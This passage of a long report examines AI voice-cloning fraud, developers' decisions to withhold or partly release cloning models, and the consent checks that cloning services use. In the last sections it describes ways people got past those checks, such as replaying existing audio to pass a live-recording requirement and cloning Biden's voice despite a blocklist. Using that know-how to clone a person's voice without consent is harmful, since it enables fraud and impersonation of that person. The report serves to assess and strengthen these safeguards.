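In October 2024 a similar approach to a New York investment firm failed. The employee who received the messages approved a transfer of $2.85 million, Edelson reports, but the firm's operations department stopped it. That department had not heard the story, so the quality of the imitation made no difference.

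Withholding one speech model probably would not have stopped a group like this. The group had about 19 months, thousands of targets and plenty of money, so it could try one tool after another. For live calls, it could also have used voice conversion, which withholding a text-to-speech model does not affect. If the group used a hosted service that kept good records, those records might have helped investigators afterwards.

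### Why public figures are a special case

Sharma and colleagues note that politicians, media personalities, influencers and voice actors often have many recordings online. A zero-shot system needs only a few clean seconds of speech, and a president's public recordings provide hours of it in many moods, much of it recorded with good microphones. An impersonator can look for a clip that already has the right emotion, or collect enough audio for fine-tuning. Chief executives who speak at conferences or to investors are nearly as exposed.

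Public figures' habits of speech are public too, and Kramer needed no research to think of "malarkey".

Fame also brings some protection, because many people can check a public statement and contradict it. Within a day of the robocall, Sullivan had reported it, the White House had denied it and journalists were covering it. State and federal investigators followed. Private individuals can rarely count on such a response. Sharma and colleagues add that a celebrity such as Scarlett Johansson may be able to use the law and get cooperation from online platforms, while voice actors, influencers and the general public have weaker protection. They mention a school athletic director who used a clone to attribute racist remarks to the principal. A principal has recordings in circulation and a reputation that a fake can damage, but no press office to help deny it.

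A denial still reaches people more slowly than a phone call. Sullivan spent Sunday evening and all of Monday trying to correct the message before voting began on Tuesday, but she could not reach everyone who had heard it.

The protection largely disappears when the fake goes to one person in private. A chief executive can deny a fake call to an employee only after learning of it, whereas Biden's staff were denying one that thousands of people had received. To keep the calls secret, the fraudsters used nondisclosure agreements, told employees not to talk to colleagues, and moved conversations to private messaging services. Unlike faults in the voice, pressure to act quickly and quietly remains a warning sign however good clones become, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* treats it as a major one.

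### What the loss figures cannot show

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the totals for all internet crime at 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. AI-related fraud therefore accounted for 2.2% of the complaints and 4.3% of the losses.

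None of these figures measures cloned-voice fraud alone, because the category also covers fake social media profiles, forged identity documents and videos. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million total, or 71%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some of those scams may have used a cloned celebrity voice, so the remaining $261 million is not an upper limit for voice fraud. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults lost $352 million of the total, but that sum also includes both calls impersonating relatives and other kinds of deception.

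The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints. Investment scams dominate the AI category, and their victims tend to lose large sums with or without AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes a fraud twice as profitable.

The count also depends on what victims write. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* says it covers complaints that "contained references to" AI. The FBI warns that the true figures may be higher. A victim who never suspects a clone will not mention one, and a company that loses money to a false chief executive may report it as business email compromise, the FBI's category for fraud that impersonates a company's staff or suppliers. Losses in that category came to $3 billion in 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The count could also be too high.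 Someone who heard a human impostor on a poor line may later decide it was AI, and the victim of an investment fraud that merely advertised AI trading software might mention AI in a complaint.

Checking a complaint would require a recording, which most victims of a live call do not have. Even with one, a detector can be wrong about compressed phone audio. The cases above show how seldom the public evidence goes beyond a statement that the voice was synthetic:

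| Case | Tool identified | Public basis for calling the voice synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall, 2024 | ElevenLabs | The maker's admission, emails, a payment record and analysis of the recording |
| Senior US officials, 2023–2025 | None | FBI statements |
| Florida officer, 2026 | None | A statement by the sheriff |
| Fideuram, 2026 | None | Two unnamed people |
| Chief executives, 2024–2026 | None | Allegations in an indictment |

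To measure how much more money fraudsters get by cloning voices, researchers would have to compare the success of the same fraud with and without a clone. Even an exact count of cloned voices would not be enough, because some victims would also have paid a human impostor. The effect of restricting tools is even harder to estimate. Investigators have publicly identified the software in only one of these five cases, so the cases cannot show how many impersonations depend on hosted services rather than downloaded models.

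## Models shown in demos but not released

Between January 2023 and June 2024, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI demonstrated four models that could imitate a stranger's voice from a few seconds of speech. The public could listen to the results but could not use the models to clone a voice. All three companies mentioned the risk of misuse, but they differed in how much they published and whether they gave outsiders any access.

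### VALL-E and VALL-E 2

Microsoft researchers published the VALL-E paper in January 2023, along with a page of audio samples, but did not release the model's weights. In the paper, they do not announce a decision to withhold the model. They warn in a short closing passage that someone could use VALL-E to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular person, and suggest building a detector for its output.

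Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E with YourTTS, a free system already available to outsiders. They gave both systems three-second samples from 40 speakers, in recordings similar to the audiobooks in VALL-E's training data, and asked listeners to rate the likeness from 1 to 5. VALL-E scored 4.38, YourTTS 3.45 and genuine recordings 4.5. On a second collection, with more varied accents, the scores were closer, at 3.81 for VALL-E and 3.70 for YourTTS, although YourTTS had trained on most of those speakers. Listeners also rated VALL-E somewhat more natural than YourTTS, by 0.12 points on the first collection and 0.23 on the second, on a scale from −3 to 3.

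*VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, June 2024) presents a successor to VALL-E that fixes the earlier model's tendency to get stuck in endless loops. The paper claims "human parity", meaning that the model's speech scored better than genuine recordings for correct words, naturalness and likeness to the speaker on two standard collections of recordings. It notes that the claim rests on those two collections alone.

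This time the paper explicitly addressed access, calling VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and saying that Microsoft currently had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public. It added that any version for use with real-world speakers should include a way to confirm that the speaker approves and a detector for synthetic speech. The headline of Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* called the model too dangerous to release, but the Microsoft statement quoted in the article only lists potential risks.

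### Voicebox

Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 with audio samples and a detailed paper, but withheld the model and code "because of the potential risks of misuse". The Independent noted that the company did not cite specific harms. The Stack contrasted the decision with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI. Four months earlier, Meta had released its LLaMA language models under a non-commercial research licence.

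Listeners gave Voicebox's clones 3.71 out of 5 for likeness, compared with 3.19 for YourTTS and 4.01 for genuine recordings.

Meta's main safeguard was a detector, which its announcement described as highly effective. In tests by Le and colleagues, it distinguished original recordings from Voicebox's speech with 100% accuracy. Much of this success probably came from the vocoder, the component that turns a spectrogram into sound, because a detector could just as easily pick out genuine speech that had passed through it. When the researchers put the genuine recordings through the vocoder too, accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing, fell to 90.7% for clips in which Voicebox had generated 90% of the speech and to 70.4% for clips in which it had generated 30%.

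The researchers trained this detector on Voicebox's output, and the test didn't measure how well it recognised speech from other systems. The detector was of little use to the public while Meta kept the model private, but would have been more useful after a leak or a release.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI built the first version of Voice Engine in late 2022. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI began showing the model to senior policymakers in several countries. That autumn, it started using the model for ChatGPT's voices and for the preset voices it sold to developers. Late in the year, it also let a few partners test custom voices, which Voice Engine could create from a 15-second sample.

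OpenAI planned a wider launch of "Custom Voices", to 100 developers, on 7 March 2024, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. It wanted developers whose apps had a social benefit or used the technology in innovative and responsible ways. It had set prices of $15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for standard voices and $30 for higher-quality ones. At either price, a script as short as the Biden robocall would have cost less than a cent.

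OpenAI postponed the launch and on 29 March announced a "small-scale preview" instead. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about ten developers had access by then. A spokesperson said the company had scaled back its plans after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. OpenAI also mentioned in its announcement that it was an election year. The robocall had gone out only two months earlier. Jeff Harris, a member of OpenAI's product staff, told TechCrunch that the company wanted to understand where the technology was dangerous and have protections in place.

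Among the partners, the education company Age of Learning used the model to produce voice-overs for children, and HeyGen used it to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice. Dimagi used it to give community health workers feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, an informal language popular in Kenya, and Livox used it to offer voices to people who cannot speak.

OpenAI made these partners agree to several conditions:

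- They could not impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right to do so.
- They needed explicit and informed consent from the original speaker.
- They could not build a way for individual users to create their own voices.
- They had to tell their audience that the voices were AI-generated.

OpenAI also monitored how the partners used the model, and watermarked the generated audio so that it could trace it back to Voice Engine. It said that any widely released voice-cloning service, whether its own or another company's, should verify that the speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and should have a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

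In the announcement, OpenAI urged society to prepare whether or not the company ever released the model widely. Its most concrete advice was to phase out voice-based authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information. It also called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and better ways to trace where audio and video come from.

The advice to banks was sound even without Voice Engine, since the Australian government's voice check had already accepted a clone made from four minutes of speech. Cloning from a 15-second sample would make far more people vulnerable, since many more have that much audio online. But neither of OpenAI's two posts about the model includes how often its clones got past a voice check, so a bank could not use them to estimate its own risk.

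In May 2025, more than a year after the preview, Voice Engine was still available only to selected partners. OpenAI has since opened custom voices to eligible customers. Its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (September 2026) lists them among the features of a newer model. OpenAI is also retiring older preset voices, apparently including the ones that Voice Engine powered. *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (Snell, 2026) reports that the company will shut off three older speech models on 6 January 2027.

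### What a published paper passes on

Microsoft and Meta withheld their weights but explained their methods in detail. The VALL-E paper gives the size of the networks, the training settings and the hardware, 16 graphics cards. The model was trained on an existing collection of audiobooks and used an existing codec. Wang and colleagues believed that a larger model and more data could almost solve zero-shot cloning.

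Within months of the paper's publication, Le and colleagues at Meta built their own version of VALL-E to compare speeds. It took 6.2 seconds to do what took the original 10. They did not use this version in place of VALL-E in their listening tests. They could build the system from the paper, but matching the quality of its speech would also have required a full training run.

Other teams trained similar models. In June 2024, Chen and colleagues listed a series of systems that followed VALL-E in treating speech generation as a language-modelling task. Two of them, UniAudio and BASE TTS, had scaled the approach up to a billion parameters and 100,000 hours of speech. F5-TTS, a free model, uses flow matching and learns by filling gaps in speech, as Voicebox does.

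OpenAI published much less about Voice Engine than Microsoft and Meta did about their models. It explained that Voice Engine starts from random noise and gradually turns it into speech, but its two posts don't give the model's size, its training data or any test scores. This would have made Voice Engine harder to copy, although other developers could use the methods Microsoft and Meta had published instead.

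When a developer publishes a method but withholds the weights, a laboratory with speech researchers and a few dozen graphics cards can still rebuild the model. Someone without those skills and resources can't use it to fake a call until one of those laboratories releases its version.

### How long the public waited for an equivalent

Withholding VALL-E did not delay access to basic voice cloning, because YourTTS could already clone a voice from three seconds of audio when VALL-E appeared, though less faithfully. A useful measure of the delay has to compare the quality of the models' output, which is difficult when outsiders can't run the withheld model.

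Withholding VALL-E delayed public access to a comparable model by at most about 14 months. In March 2024, researchers released VoiceCraft, a downloadable model that they reported was better than VALL-E. They could not have run Microsoft's own copy of VALL-E, so their result depends on how closely their substitute matched it.

For Voicebox, speaker similarity offers a rough comparison. Voicebox scored 0.662 on a test where pairs of genuine recordings scored 0.754. F5-TTS, released in October 2024, scored 0.647 on a different English test where genuine recordings scored 0.730. As a share of the score for genuine speech, that gives

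$$\text{Voicebox: }\frac{0.662}{0.754}\approx 0.88\qquad\text{F5-TTS: }\frac{0.647}{0.730}\approx 0.89.$$

By this measure, F5-TTS had caught up after about 16 months. This assumes the two tests are about equally hard and leaves out naturalness and word errors.

OpenAI published recordings of Voice Engine but no scores, so other models can be compared with it only by the length of the sample they need. VoiceCraft needed a few seconds and came out in the same month as the Voice Engine preview. Zonos, the free model that ran on a gaming graphics card, followed 11 months later. It is not known whether either model matched Voice Engine's quality.

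VALL-E 2 is even harder to compare with released models, because its developers claimed that it beat genuine recordings, while F5-TTS reached 89% of the genuine score. By early 2026, Qwen3-TTS could also clone a voice from three seconds of audio, but a fair comparison with VALL-E 2 would need the same listeners to hear both models read the same sentences.

| Withheld model | First shown | Free download used for comparison | Delay | Basis of comparison |
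|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | January 2023 | VoiceCraft, March 2024 | At most about 14 months | Test by VoiceCraft's developers |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | F5-TTS, October 2024 | About 16 months | Similarity as a share of the genuine score |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | VoiceCraft, March 2024, or Zonos, February 2025 | 0 to 11 months, if either matched it | Length of sample only |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | Qwen3-TTS, early 2026 | Not established | No shared test |

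These delays would be shorter if this report missed an earlier downloadable model. The delays are measured from the day each company showed its model. OpenAI had Voice Engine for about 15 months before previewing it, so counting from its invention would give a much longer head start.

### Whether withholding was worth it

OpenAI argued that society needed time to adapt. A bank that starts promptly can replace a voice check in about a year, and the preview gave banks a public reason to start. But a company that withholds a model can only give others time, not make them use it, and some banks still rely on voice checks today.

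OpenAI also didn't strictly need to withhold the model to help people prepare, since it could have issued the same warning while launching the product. But it would have been less credible, and another cheap cloning tool would have been on the market before anyone had acted on the warning.

Chris Smith, who wrote the BGR article, worried about criminals, but also about the "average Joe" who might clone a friend's voice for fun. He pointed to the fake images people made once ChatGPT had an easy image generator, and argued that people would use a voice-cloning feature the same way. He wanted OpenAI to wait until most people could recognise a cloned voice or companies could label one reliably.

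This concern is plausible because many casual users won't bother to install a model or sign up for a specialist service. It applies less well to the launch OpenAI postponed, which covered 100 selected developers and did not include a cloning button in ChatGPT. If OpenAI had held those developers to the same terms as its preview partners, individual users still could not have created their own voices.

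The obvious objection to withholding the model is that people could already buy voice cloning elsewhere. *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024), an Associated Press report in Fortune, noted on the day of the preview that several start-ups sold it, some to the general public. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), ElevenLabs had recently raised $80 million and counted more than 40% of the 500 largest US companies among its users. Kramer's helper had used ElevenLabs for the Biden robocall.

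Those services were not perfect substitutes. SiliconANGLE also relayed that Voice Engine was priced well below ElevenLabs, and The Decoder's *VALL-E 2* noted that commercial software needed longer samples than Microsoft's model. Needing a longer sample could be an obstacle for someone who has only a few seconds of a private person's voice, but not for someone imitating a president. Withholding VALL-E 2 may therefore have protected ordinary people more than the public figures who featured in most of the warnings.

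A review of language models, which followed a workshop held with Stanford University, found very little evidence that openly released models help bad actors more than closed models or non-AI tools do (Princeton Engineering, 2024). The finding carries over only partly to voices, because a person without AI can write a misleading letter but needs a gifted impressionist to imitate a stranger's daughter. Closed voice services also differ in how carefully they check consent, so the comparison with closed models depends on the service.

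PC Gamer's *Microsoft's latest speech generator is so good it's afraid to release it* questioned whether Microsoft was sincere or had found a "clever marketing ruse", and doubted that VALL-E 2 or something like it could stay contained for long. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to seek attention, having applied to trademark the name Voice Engine ten days before the preview. But it had prospective customers and had set prices, so the postponement probably cost it some sales.

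A company can want publicity and still be right about the danger, so its motives don't show whether withholding a model reduces harm. Its motives matter more in deciding how much to trust its claims. Outsiders could not use voices they chose to test the claim that VALL-E 2 had reached "human parity". Independent experts who want to develop detectors or warn banks are also limited when they can study only the clips a company selects.

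Supporters of withholding also hope that it sets an example. Three large companies made similar decisions within 18 months, and other developers could copy the consent checks that OpenAI and Microsoft's researchers proposed. Kyutai and Mistral later withheld the cloning component of their downloads, but Alibaba's Qwen team published everything.

While a model is withheld, people with good reasons to clone a voice have to wait. Chen and colleagues suggest that VALL-E 2 could help people with aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, or with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually takes away speech, but neither group could use it. OpenAI's partner programme was a compromise, since it let doctors restore a patient's voice without opening the model to everyone. But it reached only the patients of a chosen partner, and ten developers could not cover every worthwhile use.

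Paid services again reduce the difference. If ElevenLabs was good enough to make withholding pointless against impostors, it was also good enough for many of the patients who were waiting, so critics can't easily claim that the restriction was both useless and very harmful to legitimate users. However, an impostor needs only a minute of convincing audio, while someone who has lost their speech needs an affordable voice that will still be available in ten years.

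Even legitimate users who get access depend on the provider to keep a model running. Snell describes Listen Later, an app that reads saved articles aloud in OpenAI's preset voices and has many visually impaired users. Some have listened to the same voice for years, but the app will have to give them a different one when OpenAI switches off the old models in January 2027.

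## Models released without their cloning component, or withdrawn after release

In 2025 and 2026, ByteDance, Kyutai and Mistral each published a speech model with ready-made voices but withheld the encoder needed to add new ones. Microsoft released a complete cloning model in August 2025 and withdrew most of it within two weeks. Three months later, it published a smaller model with fixed voices.

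### Why the remaining parts cannot read a recording

Users need the codec's decoder to produce any speech, but they need the encoder only to add a new voice. A developer can therefore encode chosen recordings privately, publish the resulting small files as preset voices, and leave the encoder out of the download.

A recording can't be fed directly into the released parts of Voxtral, because its speech model takes in audio as codes that it looks up in tables. According to *Voxtral TTS*, each of the 37 codes in a frame has its own table, and the model adds up the 37 entries to represent one frame, which covers 0.08 seconds. A sound file has 1,920 measurements for the same 0.08 seconds, and the tables have no entries for them.

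The encoder cuts the recording into pieces of 240 measurements, then condenses the 100 pieces in each second of audio into 12.5 frames. It describes each frame with 292 numbers, turning 256 of them into the semantic code and the other 36 into the acoustic codes. Mistral trained the encoder and decoder together, so the codes work only with this pair. Voxtral couldn't use codes from another system's encoder, such as EnCodec's.

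The missing encoder also hinders ordinary fine-tuning, because a user would first have to turn the target speaker's recordings into codes. Outsiders have nevertheless restored missing cloning functions in some such releases, so leaving out an encoder makes cloning harder but does not permanently prevent it.

### Ready-made voices and reviewed additions

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published MegaTTS 3 in 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use. On the download page, ByteDance explains that it left out the encoder's weights "for security issues". Without them, a person who wants to use a voice needs both a recording and a matching file of numbers that ByteDance has already extracted from it.

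Researchers who wanted to test the model on other voices could submit clips of up to 24 seconds. ByteDance promised to check each clip for safety issues and then add its file to the public collection. It didn't explain on that page how it would check or whether it would ask for the speaker's consent. Even a light check would put off many impersonators, who would have to send the victim's voice to ByteDance, wait for an answer, and then work with a file that everyone could see.

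When it first demonstrated its model in May 2025, as part of a voice assistant called Unmute, Kyutai (2025) promised to provide access to the cloning component "in a controlled way". When it released Kyutai TTS on 3 July, it offered a library of voices instead and said in the announcement that it was withholding cloning "to prevent abuse".

The library has hundreds of voices, many of them from research datasets. Volunteers could add their own, and according to Kyutai they had submitted 374 by February 2026, of which 228 passed verification. The donated clips carry a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose, so people who wanted their own voice in Kyutai TTS through this scheme had to let everyone else use it too. This made the scheme poorly suited to patients about to lose their speech. ByteDance's public collection had the same drawback.

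The laboratory Kyutai promises in its *Privacy Policy* to delete a donor's voice on request by updating the datasets it has released. It can't delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

A fixed list of voices also doesn't guarantee that everyone on it agreed to be included. Kyutai's library includes a clip of Charles de Gaulle from his radio appeal of 18 June 1940. In a note beside it, a developer admits to not understanding exactly how the licence works, but assumes that the recording is in the public domain. An imitation of de Gaulle is unlikely to deceive anyone over the phone, but a less careful developer could include a living politician, and users could then impersonate that person without an encoder.

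In Kyutai's own tests on 15 English news articles, its clones had a speaker similarity of 77.1% and a word error rate of 2.82%. Chatterbox, a free model that includes cloning, scored 70.3% and 5.47%. By these figures, someone who used Chatterbox in July 2025 because they couldn't access Kyutai's cloning would have got a clone that sounded somewhat less like the speaker and made about twice as many word errors.

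The restriction lasted 194 days. On 13 January 2026, according to Kyutai's *Blog*, the laboratory released Pocket TTS, which can clone a voice on an ordinary laptop. Withholding part of the older model then lost most of its effect, even though Kyutai had not published that part.

Kyutai now relies on a form instead of a technical barrier. According to Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, the model's download page, users must share their contact information and accept terms that forbid cloning without "explicit and lawful consent" before they can download the cloning weights. The contact details might help trace someone after an incident, if they are genuine. But the model runs on the user's own computer, so Kyutai cannot see whose voice the user clones.

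### Cloning as a paid service

Mistral released Voxtral TTS on 26 March 2026. According to Mistral's listing, the public files are mainly 8 gigabytes of weights and a folder of ready-made voices. The public version does not accept a recording of a voice to clone, but Mistral's hosted service does. Mistral advertises that the service can clone any voice from as little as two or three seconds of audio.

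The service costs $0.016 per 1,000 characters of text. At 150 words a minute and six characters a word, including spaces, an hour of speech comes to

$$60\times150\times6\times\frac{\$0.016}{1{,}000}\approx\$0.86.$$

Price is therefore no obstacle to an impersonator. The remaining obstacle is the policy in Mistral's *Voices*, a page of instructions for developers, which forbids customers to impersonate others or clone voices without explicit consent. The request described there requires only a name for the voice and an audio sample, and has no field for a recording of the speaker agreeing. A dishonest customer could break the rule, but would do so on Mistral's computers, where the company can keep records and close the account.

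Withholding the encoder serves both safety and Mistral's commercial interest. It prevents anonymous cloning with the downloaded model, and a business that wants its own voice has to pay Mistral. The free version also advertises the model. Mistral's researchers announce the release of the weights in their paper without mentioning the missing encoder, and the company's launch announcement gives no reason for leaving it out, so outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

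The licence raises the same question. Slator, a translation-industry news site, points out in *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) that Mistral's earlier Voxtral models, which transcribe and analyse speech, came with a licence that permits commercial use, while the new model's licence does not. Mistral AI says the preset voices come from datasets with non-commercial licences and the model inherits their terms, which explains the licence but not why Mistral withheld the encoder.

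The motive for a restriction may affect how long it lasts, though not how well it works. Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory, offered free cloning after six months. Mistral sells cloning, so doing the same would mean giving away a product. However, that commercial interest could also make Mistral less strict with paying customers, since it loses revenue whenever it refuses to clone a voice.

The released model was still useful without cloning, since many applications, such as customer service lines, need a pleasant voice rather than a particular person's. It had 86,736 downloads in one month, though that figure doesn't show how many people used it or for what.

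### VibeVoice: ten days of open access

Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model for generating podcasts and other long conversations, on 25 August 2025, fourteen months after its researchers presented VALL-E 2, which was withheld. Users supplied a script and a voice sample for each speaker. According to the *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025), the model could generate up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers in one pass.

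It could handle such lengths because its codec uses only 7.5 frames a second. Ninety minutes comes to

$$90\times60\times7.5=40{,}500\text{ frames,}$$

which fits into the roughly 65,000 positions the model can consider at once. At EnCodec's 75 frames a second, the same conversation would take 405,000 frames.

On 4 September, Microsoft deleted the largest version, with seven billion parameters, and took down the project's code, according to a notice posted with a copy of it. The next day it restored the project page without the code. Microsoft explains in *VibeVoice* that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", which was research. It did not describe those uses or say how many there were, so nobody outside the company can judge whether they included fraud.

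The withdrawal may have begun as a pause. In an earlier version of the statement, Microsoft wrote that it had disabled the project "until we are confident" about its use. In the later version, it wrote only that it had removed the text-to-speech code. Microsoft still links to the weights of a smaller version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but has disabled its online demonstration.

By then, Microsoft could no longer recall the model. Someone had saved the code about two days before Microsoft removed it, and posted it along with the weights on the day the originals disappeared. A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so Microsoft couldn't switch it off. Deleting the originals doesn't affect downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can put it online again. A developer can ask a website to take down a copy it finds, but it can't find private copies.

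Copies of the withdrawn version were still circulating in April 2026. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, called it the most impressive speech model they had run on their own computer. Another said it was slow and used a lot of memory, and usually preferred another model, Chatterbox.

The withdrawal probably stopped people who looked only at Microsoft's page. It also left the remaining version harder to use, and one commenter complained that it had no documentation. But impersonators lost little, because free models could already fake a short voicemail. The withdrawn model's unusual strength was long conversations between several people, which would help someone fake a podcast or a recorded meeting far more than a short voicemail.

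Microsoft also left the technical report public, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the work for 2026. Other laboratories could still learn how to build a similar system.

### A smaller model with fixed voices

On 3 December 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, a model with 0.5 billion parameters. It starts producing speech after about 300 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a live conversation, where the listener has little time to check who is talking. This time, Microsoft removed the encoder, which it calls the acoustic tokenizer, so that users could not create their own embeddings. It supplied ready-made voices and asked anyone who needed another to contact the team.

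Microsoft said it supplied voices in this form to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to shorten the delay before speech starts. The delay is shorter because the model doesn't have to process a recording first. Mistral's safer choice also had a benefit for the company besides safety.

Microsoft also built in an audible disclaimer, which would spoil most impersonations if it stayed in the recording. *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, the model's download page, forbids live impersonation on phone or video calls and any attempt to disable the safeguards, including the watermark. Leaving out the encoder is a stronger measure because it also hinders fraudsters who ignore those terms. Microsoft left it out before release, so there was no official copy for anyone to save.

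### How soon a free substitute was available

The table compares each restricted release with a free model that could clone voices. The dates show when a substitute existed, not whether it was as good.

| Restricted release | Free substitute with cloning | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| MegaTTS 3, 2025 | F5-TTS, October 2024 | None |
| Kyutai TTS, July 2025 | Chatterbox, already in Kyutai's tests | None, but lower quality |
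| VibeVoice (largest version), withdrawn September 2025 | Copies of VibeVoice itself | None |
| VibeVoice-Realtime, December 2025 | Pocket TTS, January 2026 | At most 41 days |
| Voxtral TTS, March 2026 | Qwen3-TTS, January 2026 | None |

Pocket TTS is the comparison for VibeVoice-Realtime because it is also small and quick to respond. It produces its first sound after about 200 milliseconds and has a fifth as many parameters as VibeVoice-Realtime. The figure of 41 days is an upper limit because slower free models could already clone voices in December 2025, and some of the faster ones might also have worked for a live call.

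The public could still clone voices despite these restrictions, each of which only withheld the added quality of one model or made it inconvenient to get. For Voxtral, the size of that quality advantage is unknown. In Mistral's listening tests, people compared it with commercial systems from ElevenLabs and Google, but not with Qwen3-TTS, the free model an impersonator would be most likely to use instead. The software developer Simon Willison noted that people could try Qwen3-TTS's cloning in a browser, without installing anything.

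### Users' objections to partial release

Some users object on principle. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, twpc argued that withholding the encoder conflicts with open-source values, limits research, and prevents the community from finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The last argument is weak because outside inspection can uncover programming mistakes, but the danger here comes from an encoder that works as intended.

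The point about research is stronger, because detectors can make many more errors on speech from systems missing from their training data. ByteDance offered to process clips for researchers, which met part of this need, but the company had to approve each test.

Other complaints concern the label "open-source", which Microsoft still uses for VibeVoice although it has removed the text-to-speech code. Several commenters on Hacker News wanted companies to say "open weights" when they publish a model that others can run but not rebuild. Others considered this a squabble over words. The wording matters in practice for cloning, because even "open weights" can describe a download like Voxtral's that lacks the weights of one essential part.

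Kyutai drew criticism even after it made cloning available. In a January 2026 Hacker News discussion of Pocket TTS, one commenter objected to having to create an account and hand over contact details. Others saw a contradiction between the software's MIT licence, which allows use "without restriction", and the list of prohibited uses. One person replied that the licence might cover only the code, not the weights. Another commenter thought the ban on cloning without permission went too far because it would rule out satire.

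Developers who wanted to build products also complained about Voxtral's limits. According to Slator, early reactions focused on the missing voice customisation and the non-commercial licence. Some developers could easily use another model. In *TTS doesn't suck anymore*, the programmer Duarte O.Carmo praised Qwen3-TTS for its full support of voice cloning and noted that Voxtral lacked it. Users like O.Carmo can have good reasons for wanting a particular voice. When they switch to a model released with its encoder, the developer that withheld its own loses them as users and has no control over how they clone voices.

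## Consent checks on commercial cloning services

Companies that sell voice cloning as a hosted service can ask for evidence of the speaker's consent before they accept a recording. Some only ask the customer to tick a box, while others require the speaker to read a sentence aloud. Consent is hard to verify either way, because the provider has usually never met the speaker and has to judge from sound files that the customer supplies.

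### How the checks work

In the simplest check, the customer ticks a box to declare that they have the right to clone the voice, and the provider doesn't verify the claim. This can't stop anyone who is willing to lie, but lying breaks the provider's terms and gives it grounds to close the account.

A service can make consent harder to fake by displaying a sentence in which the speaker agrees to the cloning, asking the speaker to record it, and checking the words with speech-recognition software. An impersonator who has only a podcast or a voicemail greeting fails this check because the target never said that sentence. However, if every customer gets the same sentence, a recording of it doesn't show when the speaker read it or whom they meant to authorise. Some services therefore issue a new sentence for each request, which soon expires.

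An impersonator could pass a check of the words by reading the consent phrase in their own voice, then submit a sample of someone else's. To prevent this, services compare speaker embeddings from the two recordings and accept the sample only if the embeddings are similar enough, much as a bank's voice check compares a caller's voice with the customer's.

Some services also insist that the phrase come live from a microphone. For a "professional" clone, ElevenLabs gives the customer ten seconds to read a prompt aloud, then compares the result with the uploaded samples. Someone who fails gets four more attempts and must then ask for a manual review, which can involve submitting documents, according to ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification*. The limit on attempts matters because a stranger's voice occasionally passes by chance. If each attempt had a 1% chance of passing, independently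 of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-0.99^{\,n},$$

which is about 5% for five attempts and 63% for 100.

Providers can also keep a list of blocked voices. The service compares each new sample with stored recordings of famous people and refuses it if the match is too close. ElevenLabs said in *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) that its list covered hundreds of candidates, officials and celebrities. A blocklist works even if the customer lies about consent, but it doesn't protect people who aren't on it, such as a school principal or a local police officer.

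A long list also catches innocent people. Suppose the service wrongly matches an ordinary customer with any one famous voice 0.1% of the time. With 300 voices on the list, and treating the comparisons as independent, the share of ordinary customers who match at least one is

$$1-0.999^{300}\approx 26\%.$$

A provider that checks each upload against a list of famous voices has to demand a much closer match than it would for a single comparison, so it misses more genuine recordings of famous people. ElevenLabs introduced its list after the Biden robocall, and 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that the news site could still clone the president's voice.

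ElevenLabs now responds to some matches by requiring verification instead of shutting the customer out. According to its developer page *Create IVC voice*, a customer whose sample resembles a protected voice in the company's library must complete a verification step before using the clone. A customer flagged by mistake can do this in a few minutes.

### The Consumer Reports test of six services

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, an assessment of six cloning services: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Consumer Reports concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

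The researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice on each service from existing audio. IT Brew (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required only a ticked box or a similar declaration. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the researchers could "easily create" clones on these four services from publicly accessible audio.

Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers satisfied this requirement with an existing one. Recording in real time doesn't prove that a person is present, because a microphone also picks up played-back audio. Descript required a recorded consent statement. IT Brew says that Consumer Reports considered this check easy to get round, while NBC Miami calls it somewhat effective because the statement is hard to fake without another cloning service. These assessments can both be true, since the check stops someone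 who has only a recording of the target but not someone who can clone the voice elsewhere.

The researchers also found that Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked for only a name and an email address to open an account, Claburn reported in the technology news site The Register. If a customer had misused a clone, the account details alone might not have identified that customer.

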